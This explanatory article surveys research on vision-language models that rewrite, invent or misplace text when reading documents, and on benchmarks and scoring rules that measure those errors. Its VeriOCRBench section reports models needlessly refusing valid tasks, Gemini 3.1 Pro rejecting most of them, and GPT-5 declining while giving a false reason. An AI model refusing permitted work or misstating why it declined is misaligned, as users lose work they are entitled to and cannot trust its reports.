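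Liu, Shu and colleagues looked for the printed string in the intermediate layers. They passed each layer's vector through the part of the model that normally turns the final vector into token probabilities, and compared the probability of the printed token with that of the hallucinated one. Some intermediate layers favoured the printed token even though the model finally wrote the other. Layers that directed more attention to the text region tended to favour the hallucination less. The researchers then mixed the vectors of the layer with the strongest attention to the text into the final layer:

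H_new = (1 − w) H_final + w H_text

where w sets the strength of the mixture. This improved results on TextHalu-Bench by about 4 percent without any retraining. It suggests that, in at least some cases, the information about the printed string reaches the language model, which then fails to use it.

Activation patching can locate such a failure more precisely. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that produce different answers and stores the vectors, or activations, from the first run. During the second run, they replace the vector at one layer and position with the stored one and let the model continue. If the answer changes to the first run's answer, the stored vector carried information that decided it. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the decisive information is.

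To study a conflict between perception and knowledge, a researcher could use two pages that print "now" in the same place with identical pixels. On the first page, the sentence makes "now" natural and the model copies it. On the second, the sentence is "The supplier shall now be liable" and the model writes "not". The researcher would first replace the second page's visual vectors for "now" with those from the first page, at the point where they enter the language model. If the answer changes to "now", the surrounding text had already influenced how the encoder represented the word. If it doesn't change, the language model probably received an adequate representation of "now" and overrode it later.

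The next step would be to swap the vector at the position where the model is about to write. If the answer flips only when the swap is made in the last layer, that proves little, because the vector there already contains the answer. The earliest layer at which a swap flips the answer is more informative, since by then the model has largely resolved the conflict between the expected word and the printed one.

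The Amazon study measures similarity and attention but doesn't use patching, so it can't locate that layer. The interventions in *Where Vision Becomes Text* had their greatest effect about halfway through Qwen3-VL, close to where the Amazon researchers saw the vectors separate. This suggests that printed text starts to shape the answer in the middle layers and that the language prior may override it there or later, but it doesn't show which of the later layers determines the answer.

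### When context improves a reading

Relying on context is often the right choice. Liu, Li and colleagues tested models on ordinary text and on text with shuffled characters, at progressively lower image resolutions. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 was 3.6 points more accurate on ordinary text at full resolution, and 31 points more accurate at the lowest. At the lowest resolution, their own smaller model read ordinary text with 87 percent accuracy and shuffled text with 72 percent. They note that shuffled text is unfamiliar to a model in other ways too, so context may not account for the whole gap.

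Context helps a model transcribe a faint scan of an ordinary letter much more accurately, but it helps little with a faint account number. Context is also useful when the user wants the meaning rather than the exact wording, for instance to translate a note or to find every letter that mentions a receipt, including those that spell it "reciept".

A good reader would rely on context only as the print becomes less clear. Current models do rely on it more when the print is blurred, but they also rewrite misspelt words that are clearly printed. When Cheng and colleagues moderately blurred the misspelt words, the average rewriting rate rose from 26 to 37 percent. Some of that increase is reasonable, because a blurred "dolphiin" could well be "dolphin", but the 26 percent rate on clear text is harder to defend.

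### Getting a literal copy

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* lists legal documents, medical records, historical manuscripts and forensic work among the uses that need literal transcription. In these, a misspelling can be evidence, for example of who wrote a letter or which draft a clerk copied. Names, serial numbers and program code also need exact copying, because an unusual string may be correct. A pupil's handwritten working does too, because a model that corrects a mistake hides what the teacher needs to mark.

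Instructing a model to copy exactly helps only partly. The Amazon researchers added a warning to the prompt that the page might contain typos or scrambled words, and told the model not to correct anything. Qwen3-VL-4B's WER on scrambled pages fell from 2.33 to 1.73 percent, a reduction of about a quarter. But its WER on unaltered pages rose from 0.29 to 0.66 percent, so the increase in WER from scrambling fell from 2.04 to 1.07 points. For Qwen3.5-4B, WER on scrambled pages fell by about a fifth. Adding the models' reasoning mode made little difference, but this was a weak test because neither model wrote any real reasoning.

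Cropping had a larger effect on signs. When Cheng and colleagues showed the models only the marked word and a small margin, GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 30 to 6 percent. For Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, exact transcription rose from 48 to 87 percent. The crops also enlarged some of the text, so removing the scene doesn't explain all of the improvement. On a document, an agent could use the whole page to find the right field and then transcribe the value from a close crop.

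Training can also help. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images, and exact transcription rose from 68 to 82 percent. They note that the method still needs tests on independent data and other models.

Comparing several models' answers won't catch every misreading, because the models can share the same expectations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers for 474 of the 781 signs. Eighteen of those answers were wrong, and 16 of the 18 used the conventional spelling instead of the printed one.

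The most practical evidence on strings with no meaning comes from the Amazon study, which tested how well systems found ten-character product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, in 150 real product-compliance documents. Some VLMs read the page images directly. In the two-step systems, OCR software transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes. The median F1 was 69 percent for the direct models and 93 percent for the two-step systems. The best two-step system, which used MinerU2.5-Pro, reached 99 percent, and docTR, a conventional system, reached 96 percent. The comparison favours the two-step systems, because the direct models were small and had to find the codes as well as read them. Even so, one direct model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 94 percent, ahead of Tesseract's 86 percent.

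## Answering from text that is damaged, hidden or missing

A VLM that rewrites clear print overrides evidence in the image, but when a stamp covers the print, the pixels fit every candidate equally well. By Bayes' rule, the language prior alone then determines the answer. The prior is a poor guide to amounts of money. In many collections of amounts, about 30 percent begin with a 1, a regularity known as Benford's law. If a stamp hides the first digit of an invoice total, a reader who always guesses 1 will still be wrong about 70 percent of the time.

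Evidence can also be missing when the page is fully legible. A question may include a total that differs from the printed one, or refer to a discount that the invoice never mentions. The model then has to notice the problem before answering, which ordinary benchmarks rarely test. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of transcripts of historical Uruguayan documents, notes that many OCR benchmarks consist mainly of clean, modern scans. A better score on them may partly reflect better language prediction, which can be a disadvantage when the text is badly damaged.

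### Reading through damage

*Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) defines perceptual hallucination as generating information as if the model had perceived it, although the visual evidence is absent or damaged. The paper's benchmark, DocHallu, contains 2,671 pairs of images, each an original and a damaged version, across three tasks. The pairing helps isolate the cause of an error. If a model reads an amount correctly on the original but reports a different amount from the damaged copy, the damage is the likely reason.

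Every model hallucinated, and the rates were higher for numbers than for words, probably because context narrows down a missing word more than a missing digit.

Activation patching linked these hallucinations to errors in the image encoder, which the language model can then pass on and amplify. With clean but misspelt print, some evidence pointed to the language model instead. The two findings are compatible because damaged text gives the encoder less information than clean text does. The encoder's vectors may therefore already be wrong or vague when they reach the language model. An instruction to copy exactly can't repair them, although a model could still learn to recognise such vectors and abstain.

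Hwang and colleagues also used a language model to filter the answers, which reduced exposure to hallucinations by 36 percent on average and by 88 percent at best. Whether a filter is worth using also depends on how many correct answers it removes.

Models can often read damaged text correctly. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, measured how much of their accuracy survives. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 482 questions about documents, receipts, signs, handwriting and written maths problems, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They distorted each image in five ways (two kinds of blur, warping, shifted colours and simulated snow) at three strengths. For each of 18 systems they then calculated

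worst-case retention = lowest accuracy under any distortion / accuracy on clean images

The average was 0.83 for the first group of questions and 0.68 for charts, tables and diagrams. On charts, tables and diagrams, the worst distortion lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 71.5 to 61.5 percent and GPT-5.2's from 71.8 to 51.5 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking scored highest on clean images, at 78.2 percent, but fell to 48.8 percent. Shifting the colour channels a few pixels apart caused much of the loss in accuracy, probably because reading charts and tables depends on fine visual details.

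Retention, the share of clean accuracy a model keeps under distortion, can mislead when clean accuracy changes too. Asking the standard Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams from 49.4 to 76.1 percent. Its accuracy under the worst distortion also rose, from about 31 to 45 percent, but its worst-case retention fell from 0.63 to 0.59. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such prompting doesn't reliably prevent worst-case failures, but for someone with a bad scan, the gain in accuracy matters more than the drop in retention.

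OCR-Robust can't show whether a model will abstain when text is illegible. Models are told to answer without any explanation, and a reply of "illegible" would count as wrong. Cheng and colleagues also excluded heavy pixelation because it made the characters unrecognisable, but those are the cases in which a model should abstain. A correct answer to a distorted image doesn't prove that the model read the text either, since GPT-5.4 answered about 17 percent of the questions correctly with no image.

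### Teaching a model to leave gaps

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that gives credit for leaving out unreadable characters. It has 400 test items based on documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices. The researchers blurred or covered characters in the answers. For images from existing datasets, several VLMs then judged whether each damaged character was still visible, using a crop of that character. The crop hides the rest of the word, so context is less likely to make an unreadable letter seem readable. One of the judges, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is also among the models tested.

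The model should copy legible characters and leave a blank for each unrecognisable one. If a character is partly hidden but a person could still recognise it, the model should flag it and include it in the final text. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful", the e is partly hidden, the t and i are unrecognisable, and the other letters are legible, so the correct transcript is "Beau__ful". Most people could fill the gap, but a model that fills gaps in words may do the same in an identity number, where its guess would be worthless.

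The training reward uses edit distance, converted into a similarity:

s = 1 − d / max(length of answer, length of truth)

where d is the edit distance. He and colleagues compute it separately for the legible characters, the unclear characters and the final text, and add the three scores with weights:

R = c₁ s_unclear + c₂ s_legible + c₃ s_final

The separate scores are needed because a hallucination can lower the final text's similarity score only slightly. If the model writes "Beautiful" in full, the word differs from the correct transcript in two of nine positions and still gets a similarity of 0.78.

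He and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples, with reasoning produced with the help of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and then applied a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each answer relative to the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

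Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely.

The trained model averaged 58.05 on KIE-HVQA, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o and 35.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fine-tuning alone had brought it to 52.20. On three standard OCR tests, its scores stayed within two points of the original model's, so it lost little ordinary reading ability.

These figures are average similarities on a scale of 100. They don't mean that 58 percent of the answers contained no hallucination, as the paper's term "hallucination-free accuracy" could suggest. The comparison covers only models available in 2025 and favours the one trained on the task. GPT-4o scored 22.78 on legible characters and 36.13 on unclear ones. If damage were its only difficulty, it would have scored higher on the legible characters, so it probably lost many points by sorting characters into the wrong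 classes. The rows for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models are identical in every column, presumably through a copying error, so they can't be used to judge the effect of model size.

### Questions that the page cannot answer

Recognising every character isn't enough to answer some questions. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether models notice that a task is impossible as stated. Its benchmark, VeriOCRBench, has 1,600 invalid tasks, 200 for each of eight kinds of flaw, and 200 valid ones. Four of the 15 VLMs tested also drafted the tasks, and people checked all of them and corrected 7 percent.

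Some invalid tasks misstate something on the page. For example, a receipt might show a total of $50, but the user says the printed total is $500 and asks for a 20 percent tip. The model should point out the discrepancy rather than answer "$100". Other invalid tasks depend on something that is not on the page, such as a nonexistent passage or the currency of an unlabelled amount.

Each model received the tasks twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction to first check whether the image allowed an answer. The table gives the percentage of invalid tasks that three models detected under each condition, in that order.

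| Flaw in the task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text too blurred or noisy | 38.5 → 95.0 | 51.0 → 98.0 | 27.5 → 98.5 |
| Text covered or cropped out | 5.0 → 67.5 | 12.5 → 83.0 | 3.0 → 87.5 |
| Prompt misstates the text | 3.0 → 97.0 | 77.0 → 97.5 | 13.5 → 98.0 |
| Item does not exist | 5.5 → 98.0 | 86.5 → 98.0 | 38.5 → 96.5 |
| Unit, currency or similar missing | 13.5 → 65.0 | 28.5 → 67.0 | 19.5 → 72.0 |

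The large gains from a single instruction suggest that the models could often detect the problem but didn't check for it unprompted. Covered text was harder to detect than blurred text. Blur leaves visible signs of damage, while a cropped or neatly masked value may leave none, and nearby numbers can seem to fit the question.

A two-step system has a further handicap because its language model sees only the OCR transcript. Unless the OCR step reports damage, the transcript does not show, for example, that a stamp covers the total. When Zhou and colleagues combined conventional OCR with the language model o3-mini, the combined system detected 59 percent of all invalid tasks with the instruction, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.

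Models sometimes decline to answer for the wrong reason. In one task about a nonexistent "Economist's Commentary", GPT-5 declined but described the passage as illegible. A user who believed this would look for a better scan of a passage that doesn't exist. When text was covered and GPT-5 was given the checking instruction, it declined in 67.5 percent of cases but gave the right reason in only 49 percent.

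Longer documents give a model more chances to answer when it shouldn't. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, made plausible unanswerable questions by swapping details in answerable ones. For example, they changed a question about road deaths in 2009 to ask about 2011, a year that also appears in the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 2,176 candidates, and 593 remained as unanswerable. Human reviewers found about 97 percent of Gemini's positive judgements correct.

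The resulting benchmark, VRD-UQA, shows a model the document in parts, and the correct response is always "No answer". Page-level accuracy is the average share of correct responses. Document-level accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model abstains on every part. If errors were independent, a model that abstains correctly on 90 percent of pages would abstain on every page of a ten-page document only about 35 percent of the time.

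This explains much of the gap between page and document scores. On MP-DocVQA questions, OpenAI's o3 was correct on 73.8 percent of pages but only 16.3 percent of documents. The best document score among the 12 models was 58.1 percent, from Qwen2.5-VL 72B. Abstention was hardest when the detail swapped into the question appeared on the page in view, which then contained the question's words but not its answer.

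Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable improved their results. But both VRD-UQA scores cover only unanswerable questions, so the models may have judged the questions better or just refused more often. The valid tasks in VeriOCRBench help distinguish these explanations.

### Counting both kinds of error

A missed abstention means answering a question that the evidence can't settle, and a needless refusal means not answering one that it can. The next table converts the VeriOCRBench percentages into counts, combining all eight kinds of flaw.

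| Model | Missed abstentions, ordinary prompt (of 1,600) | Needless refusals, ordinary prompt (of 200) | Missed abstentions, told to check (of 1,600) | Needless refusals, told to check (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,354 | 0 | 249 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 799 | 0 | 234 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1,203 | 1 | 175 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no thinking | 1,196 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,065 | 34 | 616 | 159 |

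For most models, the instruction reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Gemini 3 Flash missed the fewest invalid tasks but refused more than a third of the valid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost useless for detecting invalid tasks, because it rejected a larger share of valid tasks (79.5 percent) than of invalid ones (61.5 percent). It also gave the right reason for only 7.25 percent of the invalid tasks.

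Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with a milder prompt that asked it to verify the task only if needed. It missed 299 invalid tasks and refused 39 valid ones, both sharply fewer than before. GPT-4o gained less from the change, refusing 5 valid tasks instead of 31 but missing 619 invalid ones instead of 299. The best wording therefore depends on the model, and developers have to test it on both valid and invalid tasks.

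The absolute counts are less certain than the pattern. GPT-4o judged the responses, and in a sample of 286 it counted 136 as rejections, whereas human reviewers counted 101. The number of missed abstentions is therefore probably higher than the table shows. The rate of needless refusals is also imprecise because it is based on only 200 valid tasks. For GPT-5 with the instruction, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 percent.

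VeriOCRBench has eight invalid tasks for every valid one, while the great majority of documents in most offices are legible. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices, 20 of which have a blurred or covered total, and GPT-5 makes errors at the benchmark's rates for those two kinds of damage. With the ordinary prompt, it would invent an answer for about 16 of the 20 damaged invoices and refuse none of the 980 legible ones. With the checking instruction, it would invent an answer for about 4 of the damaged invoices and needlessly refuse about 93 of the legible ones.

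The instruction would thus prevent 12 invented totals but cause 93 unnecessary manual checks, or about eight for each error prevented. That is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than eight checks. If more than about 14 percent of an archive's pages were damaged, the instruction would prevent more invented answers than it would cause needless refusals. Real rates will differ, since the benchmark's questions require calculation or comparison as well as reading, but the calculation shows why a company needs to know how common damage is before it chooses a prompt.

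### Why scoring only correct answers rewards guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses correctly with probability p has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. On the invoice with the hidden first digit, always guessing 1 would score about 0.3 points per question, with no penalty for the 70 percent of answers that were wrong.

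A penalty changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention still earns zero, the expected score from guessing is

p − λ(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability p of being right is greater than λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of one point and about 89 percent for a penalty of eight. The rule also discourages needless refusals, because a model that abstains on a legible total gives up a point it could have earned. However, the model has to estimate p to apply the threshold, and a model that overestimates p will keep guessing when it should abstain.

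The same incentive exists during training. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes ten answers about the hidden digit. Five abstain, four guess wrongly and one guesses correctly. If only the correct answer earns a point, the average reward is 0.1. The correct guess gets an advantage (A_i) of +3.0, and each abstention gets −0.33, the same as a wrong guess. Training therefore makes abstention less likely. If a wrong answer loses a point, the average reward falls to −0.3. Each abstention then gets +0.47 and each wrong guess −1.09. The correct guess still gets +2.03, but the advantages of the five guesses now sum to a negative number.

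Experiments by He and colleagues with different rewards on KIE-HVQA fit this explanation. Their fine-tuned model scored 57.25 on unclear characters before reinforcement learning and 61.34 after training with the full reward. Two narrower rewards left it below its starting score. Rewarding only legible characters gave 44.15, and rewarding only the final text gave 54.06, even though the final-text reward gives some credit for leaving blanks.

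## Small reading errors that change what a document says

A penalty for wrong answers works best if it is larger for serious misreadings than for trivial ones. Character error rate (CER) and most other measures of transcripts do not distinguish between the two. The table shows ten errors that each change a fact in a document. Several come from a list in *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compiled for a benchmark of document transcription. The last column gives the CER for each error on a 2,000-character page with no other errors.

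| What changes | On the page | In the transcript | Effect | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | $1,250 | $7,250 | The amount rises by $6,000 | 0.05% |
| Decimal point | 52,287.47 | 5228747 | The amount is 100 times larger | 0.10% |
| Sign | (21,330) | 21,330 | A loss, shown by brackets, becomes a profit | 0.10% |
| Unit | 5 mg/L | 5 g/L | The concentration is 1,000 times higher | 0.05% |
| Date | 04/03/2026 | 03/04/2026 | 4 March becomes 3 April | 0.10% |
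| Identifier | 123-45-6789 | 123-54-6789 | The number may belong to someone else | 0.10% |
| Negation | shall not be liable | shall be liable | The supplier becomes liable | 0.20% |
| Tick box | [x] Single [ ] Married | [ ] Single [x] Married | The applicant's marital status changes | 0.10% |
| Column headers | 2023, 2024 | 2024, 2023 | Every figure in both columns moves to the wrong year | 0.10% |
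| Struck-out text | shall not be liable, with "not" struck out | shall not be liable | A deleted word is back in force | 0% |

The transcript in the last row contains every printed character, so its CER is zero.

### Digits, decimal points and units

Hwang and colleagues found that models hallucinate numbers more often than words on damaged documents. A wrong digit usually produces another valid number. Adding up the lines of an invoice can expose a wrong total, but there is often nothing to check a dose or a meter reading against.

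Some of the most damaging errors involve small marks. If a model misses a superscript, 10⁹ becomes 109, and $450 with a footnote mark 2 becomes $4502. Swapping commas and points turns 48,215 into 48.215, which is the same number to a German reader but about 48 to an American one. Doulcet and colleagues list this swap as a critical error, but their scoring method counts it as one minor error when it occurs across a whole table. The lighter penalty makes sense only if the table's users know which convention it follows.

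Scanners produced plausible wrong numbers before VLMs did. In August 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel reported that Xerox office scanners were changing digits in scanned documents. On a building plan, three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres. In a table of costs, a 6 had become an 8. The errors came from the compression software, not from OCR. To make files smaller, the software found similar small patches of the page, stored one of them and reused it in place of the others. When it replaced a 6 with a stored 8, the scan showed a sharp, well-aligned 8. Xerox later issued software updates.

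The Xerox scanner copied the wrong digit from elsewhere on the page, whereas a VLM that misreads a digit may take the wrong one from its language prior. Neither error leaves the blur or broken characters that would warn a reader. A VLM that transcribed one of the faulty scans perfectly would be faithful to the image but wrong about the paper original, and zooming in would only show the same wrong digit.

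### Dates, names and identifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven systems extracted the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic US bank cheques. The date was the weakest field for four of the five commercial systems. Five changes to the prompt and image settings, including a format instruction and worked examples, raised GPT-4.1's date accuracy only from about 79 to 81 percent.

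Fine-tuning on about 3,000 cheques helped much more, but it also introduced a new error in one model. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored an F1 of 0.957 on dates in the main test, but on 400 cheques from another public dataset, it wrote "06/05/2024" every time. Patel and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every cheque was dated 2024. That explains the year but not the repeated day and month. Someone checking a single transcript would see a recent, properly formatted date and would notice the error only after comparing several cheques.

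Some of the models in the cheque study also misread names, confusing "Villegas" with "Villages". If an account number should contain only digits, software can easily catch a letter O in place of a zero. Two transposed digits are still digits, so software can detect the error only if the number includes a check digit or appears in another record.

### Tick boxes

A tick contains no text, so a model has to see whether the box is marked and connect it to the right label, and the language prior helps little with either. Patel and colleagues also tested this on synthetic insurance application forms with 36 fields: nine for tick boxes or yes-or-no answers, 22 for structured text such as names and dates, and five for free text. The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 test forms.

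| System | Tick-box fields | Structured text | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the image | 0.476 | 0.934 | 0.768 |
| OCR followed by GPT-4.1 | 0.398 | 0.947 | 0.757 |
| SmolVLM-500M, fine-tuned | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.895 |

On an average form, GPT-4.1 got nearly five of the nine tick-box fields wrong. The fine-tuned model, with only 500 million parameters, got about one wrong every eight or nine forms. Tick boxes account for essentially all of its overall lead over GPT-4.1. Adding an OCR step made GPT-4.1 slightly better on structured text but worse on tick boxes, probably because a plain transcript often loses the link between a mark and its label.

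The comparison favours the small model, which Patel and colleagues trained on 4,000 forms of the same kind. Such training may not carry over to other forms. When they trained the same model on cheques, its F1 was 0.854 on their own test but 0.001 on the other public dataset. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

Some of GPT-4.1's errors may be differences in format. Accepting "true" as a match for "yes" raised its overall accuracy from 0.738 to 0.768. If the whole gain came from the tick-box fields, accuracy on those fields rose by 12 points, and other mismatches of this kind may remain. Patel and colleagues don't separate wrong ticks from missing ones, although wrong ticks are harder to notice. A clerk can see that something is missing when the transcript has no option ticked, but a form still looks complete when the tick has moved from "Single" to "Married".

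### Values under the wrong label

A model can copy every number in a table correctly and still change what the table says by shifting a value or heading into the wrong column. Suppose a ledger row is blank under "Debit" and has 900 under "Credit". If the model skips the blank cell, the 900 moves left and becomes a debit. Merged cells cause similar errors. A heading such as "2024" may span two columns, one for the budget and one for actual spending. If the transcript attaches it only to the first, the headings after it shift left and label the wrong figures.

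In *CC-OCR v2*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 7,093 samples and found both kinds of error. They describe 13 typical failures across five tasks.

| Task | Typical failures |
|---|---|
| Transcribing text | Inventing text in unclear seals; drifting from a less common language into English; omitting or replacing words on crumpled paper |
| Reconstructing structure | Losing merged cells; flattening superscripts in formulas; misreading diagrams of molecules |
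| Extracting fields | Putting correct values under the wrong headers; confusing characters of similar shape |
| Locating content | Giving coordinates in the wrong format; placing the box beside its target |
| Answering questions | Misinterpreting charts; miscounting items; failing to combine evidence from several places |

Peng and colleagues illustrate these failures with examples but don't report how often each occurs. In one, they mapped the model's attention and found that it was focused on the relevant part of a table, yet the model still matched values to the wrong fields. Attention is weak evidence, but the case suggests that finding the right region isn't enough to read it correctly.

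### Struck-out and amended text

Lawyers often mark changes to a contract by striking out deleted words and underlining new ones. A plain-text transcript loses both marks. If the draft changes a late fee from $500 to $750, the transcript may read "a late fee of $500 $750", which looks odd. But if the parties have struck out a whole clause, or only the word "not", the transcript looks normal.

Doulcet and colleagues rate it as critical to lose a strikethrough or to add one to text that is still in force. They rate losing the underline that marks an insertion as major. They do not grade a transcript that omits the struck-out words. Such a transcript matches the wording of the current agreement, which may be all that a payment system needs, but a lawyer reconstructing the negotiations would lose the record of what the parties deleted.

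ParseBench-2 includes 128 pages chosen for their strikethrough and 125 for their underlining. The benchmark's general formatting score was too lenient on these pages because it also gives credit for other formatting. A transcript with no strikethrough would have scored 52 out of 100 on the strikethrough pages. Doulcet and colleagues therefore switched to an F1 score for the marked words, which lowered that result to 14.

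### How averages hide serious errors

A wrong digit adds less to the character error rate (CER) of a longer page. Scoring each field separately avoids this dilution, but edit similarity is still a poor guide to meaning. If a model reads 1250.00 as 7250.00, one of seven characters is wrong and the similarity is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. If it writes 1,250 instead, the amount is right, but the similarity is only 0.43 because the change takes four edits.

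Exact matching of whole fields gives no credit for a wrong amount, but a high average score can still hide many documents with errors. If a system reads each field with 99 percent accuracy and errors are independent, only about 67 percent of 40-field forms will be error-free. Real errors tend to cluster on poor scans, which would leave more forms error-free, but the average alone doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

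On the cheques, the measure used can also change which system looks best. GPT-5 had the highest F1 of the commercial systems, at 0.928, but got all four fields right on only 41.7 percent of the cheques. GPT-4.1 had a lower F1, 0.909, but got all four right on 45.4 percent. On these figures, a bank that has to correct every misread cheque by hand would prefer GPT-4.1.

Other scoring rules ignore some kinds of error completely. For transcription, CC-OCR v2 counts matching words or characters regardless of their order, so swapping two amounts does not change the score. For some of these samples, it also removes everything except letters and digits, so 12.50 and 1250 count as the same string. When it scores short answers to questions, it accepts any response that contains the reference answer, so 1250 gets full marks when the correct amount is 250.

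The benchmark's extraction task is much stricter. Both the field name and the complete value must match after basic clean-up, so one wrong character makes the whole field wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.0 on transcription and 69.4 on extraction. The two tasks use different documents, so the scoring rules explain only part of the gap. But a transcription score of 94.0 doesn't mean that 94 percent of the amounts on a form would be assigned to the right fields.

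Average scores can also be misleading for tables and page layout. Doulcet and colleagues describe a table of 459 cells that scored 98.7 out of 100 despite ten wrong numbers, under the measure used in the benchmark's first version. The same measure gave 13.2 to a table whose rows and columns had been swapped, even though each value kept its labels. On another page, a measure based on edit distance gave 63.8 to a transcript that moved a sidebar and 81.9 to one that deleted it.

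### Altered names in the Uruguayan archive

*When Low CER is Not Enough* examines the errors that a low average character error rate (CER) can conceal in real documents. It tests 17 models on 175 pages from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of over three million pages. Government agencies produced most of the collection during the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Investigators use such archives to reconstruct state violence and identify its victims, so a wrong name can matter more than dozens of misspelt words.

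The lowest median character error rate (CER) was 1.72 percent, from Qwen 3.6 with reasoning on. The best conventional system, docTR, had a median of 5.74 percent. On a 2,000-character page, 1.72 percent is about 34 character edits. Changing the surname "Pérez" to "Gómez" takes only three, so a transcript could misidentify several people and still have a CER that low.

The researchers found errors of this kind when they compared transcripts with the pages. Some VLMs added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. Others replaced one person's name or one country with another. The altered sentences still read naturally, and in most cases the original words were clearly legible. The models also made up text for patches that nobody could read, although the prompt told those that accept free-form instructions to mark unreadable text and not to invent anything. Different models wrote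 different words for the same patch, which suggests the words came from their language priors.

The study concludes that VLMs consistently outperform conventional OCR on the standard measures, but the means show this less clearly than the medians. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had a mean CER of 11.17 percent, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23 percent. VLMs transcribed most pages well but occasionally skipped large parts of a page or kept repeating the same text, often after a long row of dots. DocTR's mistakes affected many more words, with a mean WER of 31.4 percent compared with Qwen's 15.1 percent.

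The researchers didn't count how often each kind of error occurred, so their examples show that a low CER can coexist with invented or altered names, but not how common such names are. They propose marking the names, dates and identifiers on each page in advance and scoring them separately. This would also measure how often such errors occur.

### Grading errors by their consequences

ParseBench-2 extends a similar idea by setting a penalty for each kind of error. Doulcet and colleagues of the document-software company LlamaIndex collected 4,317 pages to test text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and the location of content on the page. They sorted possible changes to a transcript into four levels by how each would affect someone using the transcript.

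| Level | Definition | Required fall in the score (out of 100) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead a reader | At least 10 | A tick moves to another option |
| Major | Leaves a visible gap | At least 5 | A value is missing but its label remains |
| Minor | Preserves the meaning | 1 to 25 | A surname contains a typo |
| Harmless | Changes only the representation | None | A form's fields appear as a two-column table |

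The scoring rules were developed by changing one thing at a time in correct transcripts and measuring how far the score fell. Coding agents then proposed revisions to the rules, and people reviewed them. An early version, for example, treated some numbers in tables as ordinary labels, so changing 35 to 3.5 lowered the score too little. After a revision, this error lowered the score by at least ten points on 98 percent of tables, up from 56 percent.

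The scoring has to ignore differences of notation without ignoring differences of meaning. For ordinary text, it strips out formatting marks and gives extra weight to numbers, identifiers, units, currency signs and words such as "not". For tables, it combines each value with its labels, for example

(Europe, Revenue 2024, 901)

A table has the same combinations of values and headings whether the transcript uses Markdown or HTML. If the transcript wrongly puts 901 under 2023, the combination changes and the score falls. Forms are scored similarly. Each entry must have the right value and label, but the format may differ, so 08/23/2026 may appear as "August 23, 2026".

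Except for the location of content, the score for a page is the lower of two numbers:

score = min(m, c)

Here m measures how much of the content the transcript recovers, and c is a cap that depends on the errors found. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cap is

c = 1 − 0.10 n_critical − 0.05 n_major − min(0.15, 0.01 n_minor)

with a minimum of zero. Each n is an adjusted count of errors at that level. The first error always counts in full. Later ones usually count for less on long pages, where there are more opportunities to make them. For critical errors in text, k errors on a page of N words and numbers count as

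n = 1 + (k − 1) × min(1, 400/N)

Five wrong numbers on a page of 300 words count as five and cap the score at 50 out of 100. On a page of 1,200 words, they count as 2.33 and cap it at 76.7. But a single wrong number lowers the score by at least ten points, however long the page is.

On a short page, the recovery score m can be lower than the cap, in which case m becomes the final score. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" in a 56-word insurance notice sets the cap at 90, but m is 83.2. Swapping two paragraphs in the same notice gives a score of 95, and harmless formatting changes leave the score at 100.

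### What ParseBench-2 found

The new scoring followed the severity levels much more closely than older measures did. For formatting, it imposed the required penalty in 96 percent of tests with a critical error, compared with 5 percent for the benchmark's first version. It wrongly penalised at most 3.4 percent of harmless variations for any content type. For tables it penalised none, whereas the older measure penalised 80 percent. The comparison favoured the new scoring, though, because Doulcet and colleagues used the same tests to develop it.

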